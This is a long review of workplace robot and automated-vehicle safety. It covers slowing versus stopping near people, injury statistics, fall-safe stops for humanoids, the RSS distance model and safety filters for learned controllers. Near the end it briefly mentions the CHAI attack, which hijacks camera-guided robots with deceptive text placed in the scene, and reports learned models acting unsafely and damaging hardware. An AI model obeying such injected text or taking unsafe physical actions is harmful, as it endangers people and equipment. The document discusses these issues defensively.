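In trials, robots lost less time when they slowed down near people than when they stopped. It is unknown whether fewer people get hurt, because injury records seldom list the kind of safeguard the robot had.

### Time saved in trials

*Safe physical HRI* compares five rules on one task. A KUKA arm picked up and placed objects while an operator periodically reached in to replace one of them. The arm moved at up to 1 m/s, or 0.42 m/s when it had to slow down, and repeated the task 20 times under each rule. The distances below exclude an allowance for the size of the body and the arm.

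| Where the system measures from | Arm slows when a person is within | Arm stops when a person is within |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's base | Never slows | 1.97 m |
| Robot's base | 2.13 m | 1.40 m |
| Nearest moving part | Never slows | 1.17 m |
| Nearest moving part | 1.33 m | 0.60 m |
| Nearest moving part | 1.33 m | 0.60 m, for the head only |

The last of the five rules was the fastest, and the one above it came second. Measuring from the moving parts therefore saved time, and so did slowing down before stopping. The last rule also combines speed and separation monitoring (SSM) with power and force limiting (PFL). The robot slows as the person approaches, and a hand or arm may then touch it, but it still stops for the head.

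The gain depends on 0.42 m/s being slow enough for contact. The team calculated a limit of 0.50 m/s for a blow to a chest that is free to recoil, and chose a lower speed to be cautious. But under ISO's rule the arm's effective mass is almost exactly 12 kg, the same as in the earlier example, where the robot could move at only 0.15 m/s if it might trap a hand. In a factory, the integrator would have to remove every place where the gripper could trap a hand, or accept a much slower robot. The camera that tracked the operator was also not safety-grade.

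In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on a working production line in South Korea. It inserted cables into electric motors and soldered them, with no fence around the station. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed when a lidar detected something in a zone reaching 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, and stopped when something entered the working area.

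It made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 s. Without slowing or pausing for people, it needed 159 s, so sharing the space added about 8% to production time. The team also recorded the production of ten motors and replayed the data under different rules. Compared with a robot that ignored people, the slow-down rule added an estimated 9% to production time. A rule that stopped the robot whenever the lidar detected anything within 0.2 m of the table added 23%.

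Some of that difference comes from how the two rules detected obstacles, not from slowing instead of stopping. The stop rule reacted to any reflection, and the team had found that such rules caused many false alarms in the cluttered workspace. The slow-down rule used a neural network, which is not certified for safety, to decide what counted as an obstacle. A better sensor might have made the stop rule less disruptive too.

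The robot was slower than an experienced worker, who took 141 s per motor. The station still gained a lot because the worker could run a dipping machine and inspect finished motors while the robot soldered. Kim and colleagues estimate that the time for this stage of production fell from 319 s per motor to between 160 and 176 s, and that total production time per motor fell by almost 5%. Much of this gain comes from automating the soldering, so a fenced robot with a loading opening, which the replay did not include, might have achieved it as well.

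Other reported savings vary widely, partly because researchers compare their methods with different baselines. Bajrami and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Scalera and colleagues in which continuously adjusted safety zones cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed application of ISO/TS 15066, but by at most 26.5% compared with another adjustable method. An earlier study by the same group found a 10% saving on a sorting task, as cited in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021). The 60.8% figure is therefore a poor guide for a factory that already uses well-designed zones.

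### When a slow robot loses to a fast one

A robot that always moves slowly enough to meet the contact limits never has to stop when people approach, but it is also slow when nobody is near. At 0.42 m/s, the KUKA arm covers 42% of the distance it would at 1 m/s. If the job is all movement, a fenced robot moving at 1 m/s produces more unless it stands still more than 58% of the time. If the arm is held to 0.15 m/s, the limit for a trapped hand, the fenced robot could stand still up to 85% of the time and still produce at least as much.

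The slow robot compares better with a fenced one when its arm spends much of the cycle not travelling, such as when it holds a part or waits for glue. Suppose a cycle takes 60 s at full speed and the arm travels for only 20 s. At 0.42 m/s, the cycle takes 88 s, and the slow robot produces more if the fenced one is stopped for more than 32% of the time. It also produces more if people need to reach in so often that opening a gate, leaving the cell and pressing the reset button would take up much of the shift.

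A robot that slows only when someone is near avoids most of this lost productivity. It works at full speed while it is alone, and at 42% speed when a stop-only robot would produce nothing. However, it has to react slightly earlier. In *Safe physical HRI*, the arm began to slow when the person was 1.33 m away, whereas the stop-only rule let it run at full speed until they were 1.17 m away. Slowing down could therefore lose more output than it saves if people spend most of their time in that 16 cm band.

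Each stop also loses more time than the robot spends standing still, because the robot has to brake, restart and get back up to speed. Bajrami and colleagues choose the size of a protective field by adding the loss from stops (the number of stops multiplied by the loss from each) to the time lost by running below full speed.

For example, suppose each stop delays the robot by 10 s. With a large field, the robot can run at full speed, but passers-by stop it 30 times an hour, so it loses 300 s an hour. A smaller field cuts this to 6 stops but requires the robot to run 10% slower, so it loses 60 + 360 = 420 s, and the large field is better. If twice as many people walk past, the losses become 600 s with the large field and 480 s with the smaller one, so the smaller field is better.

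Bajrami and colleagues adjusted the fields in this way in two working cells and found that productivity rose by an average of 9%. With only two cells, part of the rise may have had other causes, and they call their figures indicative. The result is still valuable because it comes from ordinary production, with passers-by and an unmodified robot controller.

Even so, the researchers could not find any customers beyond the two companies that took part. Companies worried about data protection and were reluctant to alter a cell that had already passed its acceptance tests, since any change requires a new risk assessment. The researchers cite a German survey of integrators in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. A 9% saving may not justify the paperwork, at least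 for a cell that already works.

Ordinary scanners treat driverless vehicles passing a robot as people. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose using a thermal camera to tell them apart and leaving out the allowance for a walking person when a vehicle approaches. They say this would shorten the separation distance from 3.5 m to 1.5 m for a robot moving at 2.5 m/s. But their own calculation for a person walking at 1.6 m/s gives a starting distance of 2.92 m, so the reduction would be somewhat smaller.

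The researchers tested the cameras but did not measure any effect on production. A camera with a narrow view could distinguish a person from the background at up to 4 m, but one with a wide view only at up to about 2 m. Mistaking a hot motor for a person would only waste time, but a person whose skin was mostly covered by clothing could be mistaken for a vehicle, which would remove the largest part of the safety distance.

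Fences have drawbacks that cycle times don't measure. Walter, Bexten and colleagues (2022), in *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing*, compare three layouts for fastening parts of an aircraft fuselage: a large robot behind a fence, a smaller one behind light curtains, and a mobile one with a safety zone that moves with it. They consider the fence cumbersome because workers must move very large parts in and out. With the mobile robot, a worker can follow along the fuselage and finish the places the robot cannot reach. The closer the worker may follow, the more of the job the two can do at the same time. This argument is plausible for parts that stay in one place for a long time, but the comparison is qualitative and gives no cycle times.

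Slowdowns also make production harder to plan. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes safety-related downtime as a major source of uncertainty in cycle times. A cycle that takes 60 s when the robot is alone may take 70 s or 90 s when people are around, so the next station needs either a stock of parts or spare time.

### What injury records can show

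Productivity trials are too small to measure injuries. At the serious accident rates DGUV recorded in Germany, a company with 1,000 robots would expect one serious accident every 8 to 54 years. Only national or regional records cover enough robots to compare safeguards, though they were not designed for that purpose.

The largest set of US robot-related injury claims comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's database for words such as "robot" and "cobot", and reviewers then read each description to decide whether a robot was involved. They found 1,076 claims, about 85% of which involved only medical care or no more than seven days off work.

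The researchers classified three quarters of the claims as collaborative, but this is weak evidence that working beside robots is dangerous. The descriptions were only one to three sentences long, and the label covered work such as assembly, material handling and welding, which fenced robots also do. Many of the claims also date from before 2006, when the ISO standard first provided for collaborative operation.

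| What the reviewers looked for | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Collaborative application | 75.7% |
| Autonomous or automatic robot | 3.2% |
| Type of collaboration unclear | 21.1% |
| Robot without a cage | 31.2% |
| Robot in a cage | 13.9% |
| Cage or no cage unclear | 54.8% |

Among the claims that mention whether the robot was caged, uncaged robots outnumber caged ones by more than two to one. This doesn't show that uncaged robots are more dangerous, because nobody knows how many people in Ohio worked near each type, or for how many hours. The uncaged group also includes mobile robots, such as a driverless vehicle that ran over a worker's hand.

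Many of the injuries had little to do with a moving robot arm, and neither a fence nor a speed limit would have prevented most of these. Overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, accounted for 20.6% of the claims, and falls, slips and trips for 10.6%. In 18.8% of claims, the robot was not powered.

Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that the new robot standards may have helped. That is possible, but ISO/TS 15066 appeared only in 2016, so its force limits can't explain the decline in the previous fifteen years. The researchers lacked reliable employee numbers and could not calculate injury rates, so a change in the number of workers at the insured factories could have affected the trend.

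Deaths are easier to count than minor injuries, but the totals still depend on how researchers search. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017) reports that NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne, also of NIOSH, found only 41 in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), although that study covered two more years. The official records had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the descriptions for keywords and thinks the result is probably an undercount.

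Of those 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots, and most of the robots appeared to be traditional industrial ones. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A lighter robot with a force limit might have saved some of them, but continuous limits during production would do little for someone who has to climb in beside a large robot. That worker needs the robot to stay still, and Layne recommends guarding, a complete power shutdown and locks that prevent a restart.

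Deaths hardly changed, with 19 in the first thirteen years and 22 in the next thirteen, while yearly robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot probably fell, but we can't tell from these records whether better fences, better stops or continuous limits caused the drop.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), by Sanders, Şener and Chen, identifies 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mainly amputating fingers and fracturing bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. A blunt gripper that kept within the 140 N limit for a clamped hand would be very unlikely to amputate a finger, so many of these robots probably had no working force limit or carried a sharp tool. PFL could therefore plausibly prevent some severe injuries, but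 we can't tell from these reports how many new minor ones would result from letting people work within reach of the arm.

Keyword searches can also include deaths that no robot safeguard could have prevented. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" include a worker crushed by a robot arm in February 2024 and another who died of natural causes in April 2023. The list has no column for collaborative applications. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, of which 355 were in manufacturing. Like the OSHA list, that total is not useful for comparing safeguards unless it is divided by type of safeguard and hours of exposure.

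Research on robots in general is more encouraging. According to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024), adding 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduces injuries by 1.2 per 100 full-time workers. One likely reason is that robots take over heavy and dangerous tasks, which fenced robots can do just as well. The figure therefore supports using robots, but it isn't evidence for removing their fences.

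None of these studies compares injury rates under continuous limits with rates behind fences. The claim that limits make shared work safer is based on the calculations and contact tests underlying the limits. These give good reason to expect that a correctly configured robot will rarely cause serious harm, but they don't measure how often integrators make mistakes, how often sensors miss people, or how much more contact occurs once the fence is gone.

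### Effects on the people who work beside robots

Sharing a bench with a moving machine may be stressful even for a worker who is never injured. Dinerstein's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health* summarises a study that links robots to a 5% lower risk of reporting a disability and a 4% reduction in very physical work. The study found no significant effect on workers' mental burden, but it measured exposure to robots of any kind, so it doesn't show whether working beside an unfenced arm is more stressful than working outside a fence.

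The robot at the Korean soldering station changed the operator's job. The operator used to spend about half of each production cycle soldering, and afterwards had to load or unload the robot only every 12 to 15 minutes. This probably reduces fatigue from precise manual work, but the operator also has to switch between machines more often. Kim and colleagues measured output and quality, so their figures don't show whether the operator found the new job easier.

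Fewer unnecessary stops should also give workers less reason to bypass safeguards. But people who get used to a robot that slows down for them may take less care around it. Cycle times can't show which effect is stronger. To find out, a factory would have to record how often people disable a scanner or reach past a moving arm, before and after it replaces a fence with limits.

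## What if stopping the machine is itself dangerous?

The methods described so far all rely on stopping the machine when something fails. That suits an arm bolted to the floor, but stopping protects people only if the machine is safe once it has stopped. A humanoid robot falls over when its power goes off, and a driverless car that halts in a motorway lane can be hit by the traffic behind it.

### Robots that have to balance

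A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly correcting its balance. For a robot arm, the conventional safe state is every joint braked and the power off. IEEE (2025), the international engineering association, warns in a report on standards for humanoids that this state may not be safe for them, because they can topple with their joints locked. Existing safety standards for robots cover machines whose base is fixed or stable without power. The one exception IEEE found is R15.08-1, a US standard for mobile robots whose scope could include legged machines, but it covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base.

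A falling robot releases far more energy than a bump from a slow arm. If a 60 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 470 J. In the earlier example, a chest could absorb 1.57 J before the force reached the ISO limit. Even if only 1% of the fall's energy went into someone's chest, that would be about three times this amount.

The American company Agility Robotics has therefore given Digit, its two-legged robot that moves goods in warehouses and factories, a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that after someone presses the emergency stop, the motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Digit also has a safety controller that meets performance level d (PL d), according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

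That grade doesn't measure how often the robot stays on its feet, which also depends on the floor, the load and the step it was taking. IEEE considers failures per hour a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall even when all its parts are working.

On a factory arm, a timer backs up a category 1 stop by cutting power. The same timer would make a balancing robot fall unless the robot had already sat down or reached another stable pose.

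### Alternatives to cutting the power

IEEE outlines a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The scale is an example of how a committee could classify robots, not a set of requirements.

| Level | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to all components goes off at once |
| 1 | Brakes hold the joints or absorb the energy of the movement |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it, to take up less space and cover dangerous surfaces |
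| 3 | The robot senses its surroundings, then plans and makes a quick movement to a safe state |
| 4 | The robot always works in such a way that a failure or power loss will not endanger anyone nearby |

Curling up or moving to a safe state takes power, which may have failed. IEEE therefore adds a stricter version of level 3, in which the joints keep enough power for the movement even after the main supply is lost. At level 4, the robot doesn't need to do anything after the failure, because it was already in a pose from which it would fall away from people. This limits the robot's posture at all times and could rule out useful work, since a robot that must never lean towards people would have trouble handing them a box.

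Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) could also work for a humanoid, but it would need more space. IEEE suggests, for example, a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its direction of motion. When somebody comes near, the robot puts both feet on the ground and stays almost still, ideally in a pose from which it would fall away from the person.

Suppose the robot is 1.75 m tall and needs 1 s to finish its step and settle. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 m in that time, so the robot has to react when the person is 3.35 m away, before allowing for its own travel or sensor errors. The arm in the earlier example needed only 1.09 m when moving at 1 m/s.

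Agility's new model, Digit 5, takes a similar approach. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it stops, or sits down if necessary, when its sensors detect people nearby. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a robot that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the centre of mass and shortens the reach of a fall, so a power failure a moment later should do less harm.

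Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. According to Claims Journal, Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that a warehouse can't put a 10-by-20 enclosure (presumably in feet, or about 3 m by 6 m) around each of 150 robots. A zone with a radius of 3.35 m would be 6.7 m across and could take up more floor than the enclosure, although it moves with the robot and people may walk through it. In a crowded aisle, the robot might spend much of its shift kneeling.

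Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, but we can't learn much from that record about sharing space with people if most of it comes from the older, fenced models. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a bigger risk near people. On flat floors, a wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids most of this problem.

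### Force limits and the Figure AI lawsuit

Power and force limiting (PFL) is even harder to transfer to humanoids. IEEE describes the contact limits for them as completely unknown. ISO/TS 15066 was meant for single arms on a fixed or stable base, and for contact that is part of a shared task, but a humanoid can bump into a passer-by with any part of its body, anywhere in the building.

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). He alleges that Figure fired him for warning executives that its robots could fracture a human skull. His lawyers say Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct and best documented complaints (Newsio, 2025, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*). Gruendel also says that he warned the chief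 executive and the chief engineer, and that a robot left a gash in a stainless steel door (Landymore, *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*).

Figure told the broadcaster CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

A complaint gives one side's account, so it can't establish how hard the robots hit. A force that fractures a skull would be far above the 130 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the temple. Figure or an independent laboratory could measure the force with a gauge, as integrators do for robot arms, but IEEE found no published standard test method for humanoids. Even with a reliable measurement, the two sides could disagree about what limit should apply.

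### The draft standard for balancing robots

Agility proposed an ISO standard for these machines, Automation World reports. According to ISO's proposal, existing standards leave a gap. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't apply in industry.

The planned standard ISO 25785-1 covers robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ISO, it was a committee draft under review in mid-2026. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work started in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard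 should be ready around mid-2028.

Robots may leave their enclosures before then. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected them to do so by April 2028 and described the rules for unfenced humanoids as nowhere near ready. Until the standard appears, manufacturers have to make their own case that a robot is safe enough.

The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home, where children and pets move unpredictably. Part 1 covers the robot, and ISO plans a Part 2 for installations. As with robot arms, a customer will need both, because the height of a shelf or the weight of a box affects where the robot might fall.

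### Keeping a safe distance on the road

Other vehicles can run into a car that stops. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car in the middle of a busy motorway can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, whatever it does. A rule against ever being at such risk would prevent the car from driving at all. They therefore designed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. All three worked for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

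RSS has five rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind. The model turns this into a minimum distance, d, between a car and the one in front:

d = vr × ρ + ½aρ² + (vr + aρ)²/2b − vf²/2B

Here vr is the speed of the rear car and vf is the speed of the front car. The response time, ρ, is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it can accelerate in that time. The rear car then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

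Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during the response time, at its original speed | vr × ρ | 10.0 m |
| Extra travel because it may be accelerating | ½aρ² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | (vr + aρ)²/2b | 55.1 m |
| Front car's braking distance, which is subtracted | vf²/2B | −25.0 m |
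| Minimum distance | d | 40.4 m |

At 20 m/s, this is a gap of two seconds, which many driving instructors recommend. Like the formula for a robot arm, it includes the distance the machine travels while reacting and braking. However, a person walking towards a robot shortens the gap, whereas a braking car in front keeps moving forward and leaves the car behind more room. When two cars approach each other, RSS instead adds their stopping distances, which total 131 m with the same values for both cars.

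If the gap becomes too short, the car must start braking within the response time, at a rate of at least b, and continue until the gap is long enough again. Usually it only has to slow down. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is long enough.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front if their assumptions hold. The car starts at a safe distance. The formula defines the minimum safe distance as just enough room to brake, so the car can still brake in time when the distance becomes unsafe. Braking either restores a safe distance or brings the car to a standstill without a collision, and the same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of the model with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof, and confirmed that the cars don't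 collide.

### What the proof assumes

The main objection to the formula is that a car can't determine in advance how hard the car in front will brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. The table shows how the minimum distance in the example changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 40.4 m |
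| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² as well | 12.8 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Slippery road halves the braking of both cars | 70.5 m |

If the rear car follows 40.4 m behind and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is 5 m too short. In the worst case the formula allows for, the rear car would hit the front car at 6.3 m/s, or about 23 km/h.

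A very high value for B would make such a crash less likely, but the car would leave gaps large enough to hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set reasonable values, which can differ between human and automated drivers and between dry and icy roads. This would at least make the assumption public and the same for everyone. It wouldn't help a car that fails to detect ice on the road, so the guarantee still depends on sensors and on someone's judgement of what is reasonable.

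If the car behind is following at a distance that assumes nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s², a sudden stop at 10 m/s² may cause a crash. An automated car may still have to brake that hard to avoid a pedestrian, but gentler braking would usually be safer when the problem is a minor sensor fault.

### Where a car should come to rest

A car's following distance determines when it has to brake, but the car also needs somewhere safe to stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. On a quiet street the car might stop in its lane, but on a motorway it would be better to reach the hard shoulder or the next exit, if its steering and sensors still work.

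Moving to a better place can also hurt someone. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and started moving the car out of traffic when it should have kept it still.

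Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a car left in the lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance. In this case it was the wrong choice because somebody was under the car and the system hadn't detected them. A rule to stay put after every impact would have kept the car from dragging the pedestrian, but it would leave more cars standing in traffic. A vehicle that chooses between pulling over and staying put needs sensors that can detect a trapped person, and a default action for when their readings are unclear.

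### Planning a route to a safe state

If a machine can't stop safely at once, its designers have to limit what it does during normal operation, so that it can reach a safe state after a fault. RSS does this by making a car keep enough room to brake. IEEE describes a similar constraint for walking robots. The controller calculates where the robot could put its foot down to steady itself, and allows only movements that keep such a place within reach. This is a minimum requirement, and IEEE cautions that it doesn't measure how stable the robot is.

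The machine also has to be able to reach its safe state despite the fault that makes doing so necessary. A humanoid that sits down when its battery fails needs a second source of power, and a car that pulls over when its main computer fails needs another computer that can steer. Designers therefore have to decide which faults the machine should handle, and what it will do if it can't reach the safe state.

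Testing can show that a route usually works, but rare failures are hard to rule out. If a robot falls in one out of every 1,000 attempts to sit down, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent tests will reveal no falls. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a company would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it causes no more than one death per billion hours, and then start again whenever it changed the planning software. They conclude that the limits need a proof as well as test results.

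Some robots will fall anyway, so IEEE also suggests protection that doesn't depend on the balance controller, such as soft surfaces, a low centre of gravity, air bags, or overhead gantries in hazardous areas.

Deciding what the emergency stop button should do is still difficult. The robot takes time to sit down, and its motors stay powered throughout. If the robot is crushing someone's hand, or if a faulty controller is causing the danger, cutting the power immediately may do less harm than a controlled movement, even if the robot falls. A balancing robot may need both kinds of stop, and the people working near it would have to know which one to use.

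## Can such limits contain a machine that is run by a learned model?

A conventional robot arm repeats programmed movements. Many newer robots instead use a learned model, a neural network that chooses movements based on patterns in its training data. Nobody can list in advance everything such a robot might do. Limits on speed, distance and force can still protect people if the model only chooses the movements and a conventional safety function enforces the limits. It is much harder to show that people are safe when the model is part of the safety function, for example when it locates them in a camera image.

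An ordinary robot arm already needs a separate safety system to monitor its speed, and that system works the same way whether a programmer or a learned model chose the movement.

A learned model makes the integrator's preparation harder. Under power and force limiting (PFL), the integrator lists the likely contacts and sets a speed for them, but a robot that follows spoken instructions may pick up something nobody planned for. If it picks up a bracket with a narrow metal edge, the robot's speed limit should drop sharply, but a conventional speed monitor can't detect the edge.

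### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the learned model and the motors, and changes only the commands that would break a limit. A simple one can limit the closing speed, which is how fast the gap between robot and person shrinks:

closing speed ≤ α(d − dmin)

Here d is the distance to the person, dmin is the smallest distance allowed, and α determines how early the robot has to slow down. The table uses α = 1 per second and dmin = 0.5 m.

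| Distance to the person | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m/s (the robot has to back away) |

Under this limit, the permitted approach speed falls smoothly to zero at 0.5 m. A robot that starts 2 m from a stationary person and always approaches as fast as the rule allows is 1.05 m away after one second, 0.70 m after two and 0.57 m after three. It keeps getting closer to 0.5 m but never passes it. At 0.5 m it can still move sideways or away, which a protective stop would prevent.

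Engineers call d − dmin a control barrier function. It is positive while the robot is far enough away, and under the rule it may shrink no faster than α times its current value. This maximum rate falls to zero as the function does, so the function can't become negative. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes such functions as quick to compute and minimally invasive.

Suppose a person is 1 m away and the model commands the robot to move at 0.8 m/s towards them and 0.6 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the person to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can often continue its task.

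*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compares a smooth filter of this kind with a switching filter, which overrides the controller when danger is close. In the test, a real robot arm without a filter always lifted a bag and spilled its contents. The switching filter kept the bag low but hardly let the arm move it. The smooth filter removed only the unsafe part of each command, so the arm slid the bag along the table.

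No simple formula predicts when a bag will spill, so the researchers had to train this filter on data. How well it works therefore depends on what the data covered, whereas the distance rule needs only a measurement and some arithmetic.

### What the guarantee assumes

The distance rule protects people only if the sensor is accurate. If it places a person 0.2 m too far away, the robot will stop 0.3 m from them instead of 0.5 m. The sensor should also be independent of the learned model. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an attack called CHAI, which hijacks robots through their cameras by placing deceptive text in the scene. A filter that relies on a laser scanner would still limit the robot's speed, because the scanner can't read text.

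The filter also needs a correct model of how the robot and the person move. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the rule requires the robot to retreat at 0.1 m/s when they are 2 m apart and at 1.1 m/s when they are 1 m apart. An arm with a top speed of 1 m/s can't retreat that fast, and a wall might block its path. The designer therefore has to make the robot slow down earlier or add an allowance for walking, as speed and separation monitoring (SSM) does. Parma and colleagues' controller, which briefly missed its margin, also uses a control barrier function.

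Finally, the brakes have to be strong enough for the chosen α. With α = 10 per second, an arm could approach at 1 m/s from 0.6 m away. The arm in the SSM example needs 0.15 m to stop from that speed, so it would come to rest 0.45 m from the person even if it reacted instantly. With α = 1 per second, it would have ample room to stop.

The proof also doesn't cover failures of the computer running the filter. A filter that runs as ordinary software on the robot's main computer wouldn't meet performance level d (PL d), even if its mathematics is sound.

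### Robots run by vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the can in the green bin", and outputs the robot's movements as numbers. These models can complete a task and still act dangerously while doing it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks whether simulated robots meet safety conditions throughout a task. Models that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of their attempts. In another evaluation, researchers let a general-purpose AI model steer a real robot's gripper directly, and stopped the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

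Google DeepMind says that its Gemini Robotics models need separate physical limits. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains that conventional controllers at the lowest level of a robot's software avoid obstacles and keep contact forces within safe limits, and that vision-language-action models need to work with such controllers, depending on the hardware and the surroundings. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a version that runs on the robot itself, recommends three layers: a reasoning model to judge whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers for collisions, balance and force, and safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. The card gives no speed or force limits, so whoever builds the robot has to set and validate them.

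*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that triggers low-level safety functions, such as collision avoidance, "when needed". If the learned model decides when that is, the protection would be weaker, because a mistake by the model could leave it off. A speed or force limit that protects people has to stay active whenever they are within the robot's reach.

*Your Model Already Knows* cites two earlier systems that apply filters to vision-language-action models while they run. One avoids collisions, and the other, without modifying the model, enforces rules about what an action means. With an independent filter, a company could in principle replace the model without redesigning the filter, though it would still have to check whether the new model creates new kinds of contact.

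### When a learned model locates the people

A learned model can also supply the measurement that the limit depends on. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, David Bricher and Andreas Müller of Johannes Kepler University Linz used neural networks to locate a worker in depth-camera images. A KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while the worker did other jobs nearby.

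The arm moved at up to 1.6 m/s while the worker was far enough away. When the worker came closer, the arm slowed to a speed that would keep any contact within the ISO/TS 15066 limits for the nearby body part. Based on gauge measurements, these speeds were 0.05 m/s near the head or lower legs, 0.1 m/s near the hands, arms or chest, and 0.2 m/s near the thighs. The team compared four kinds of network against a laser scanner and against an arm that always moved at the lowest speed.

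| Method | What it locates | Longest delay | Distance a person walks in that time | Error in depth | Average cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | A box around the person | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 0.40 m | 24.8 s |
| Body segmentation | The person's outline | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 0.33 m | 25.6 s |
| Pose estimation | The joints | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 0.21 m | 22.8 s |
| Body-part segmentation | The outline of each body part | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 0.15 m | 22.8 s |
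| Laser scanner | Any object | – | – | – | 27.0 s |
| Always slow | Nothing | – | – | – | 35.1 s |

The best network cut the cycle time by almost 16% compared with the scanner and by 35% compared with the arm that always moved slowly. It reacted the slowest, but it located the body most precisely and worked better than some of the others when the worker was partly hidden.

These errors are too large and too poorly understood for a safety function. Bricher and Müller calculated the position error as the average error plus one standard deviation, so if the errors follow a bell curve, roughly one reading in six would be worse. Bricher and Müller measured the delays for only five minutes per method, whereas PL d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. In some poses, body recognition didn't find the person at all, and the methods that detect separate body parts had trouble with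 outstretched arms when the worker sat far from the camera.

If the system failed to detect someone, the arm might hit their chest at 1.6 m/s instead of 0.1 m/s, which means sixteen times the force in the spring model of a collision. The system sent its speed commands through a safety controller, but the controller wouldn't prevent this because it would reliably pass on the wrong limit.

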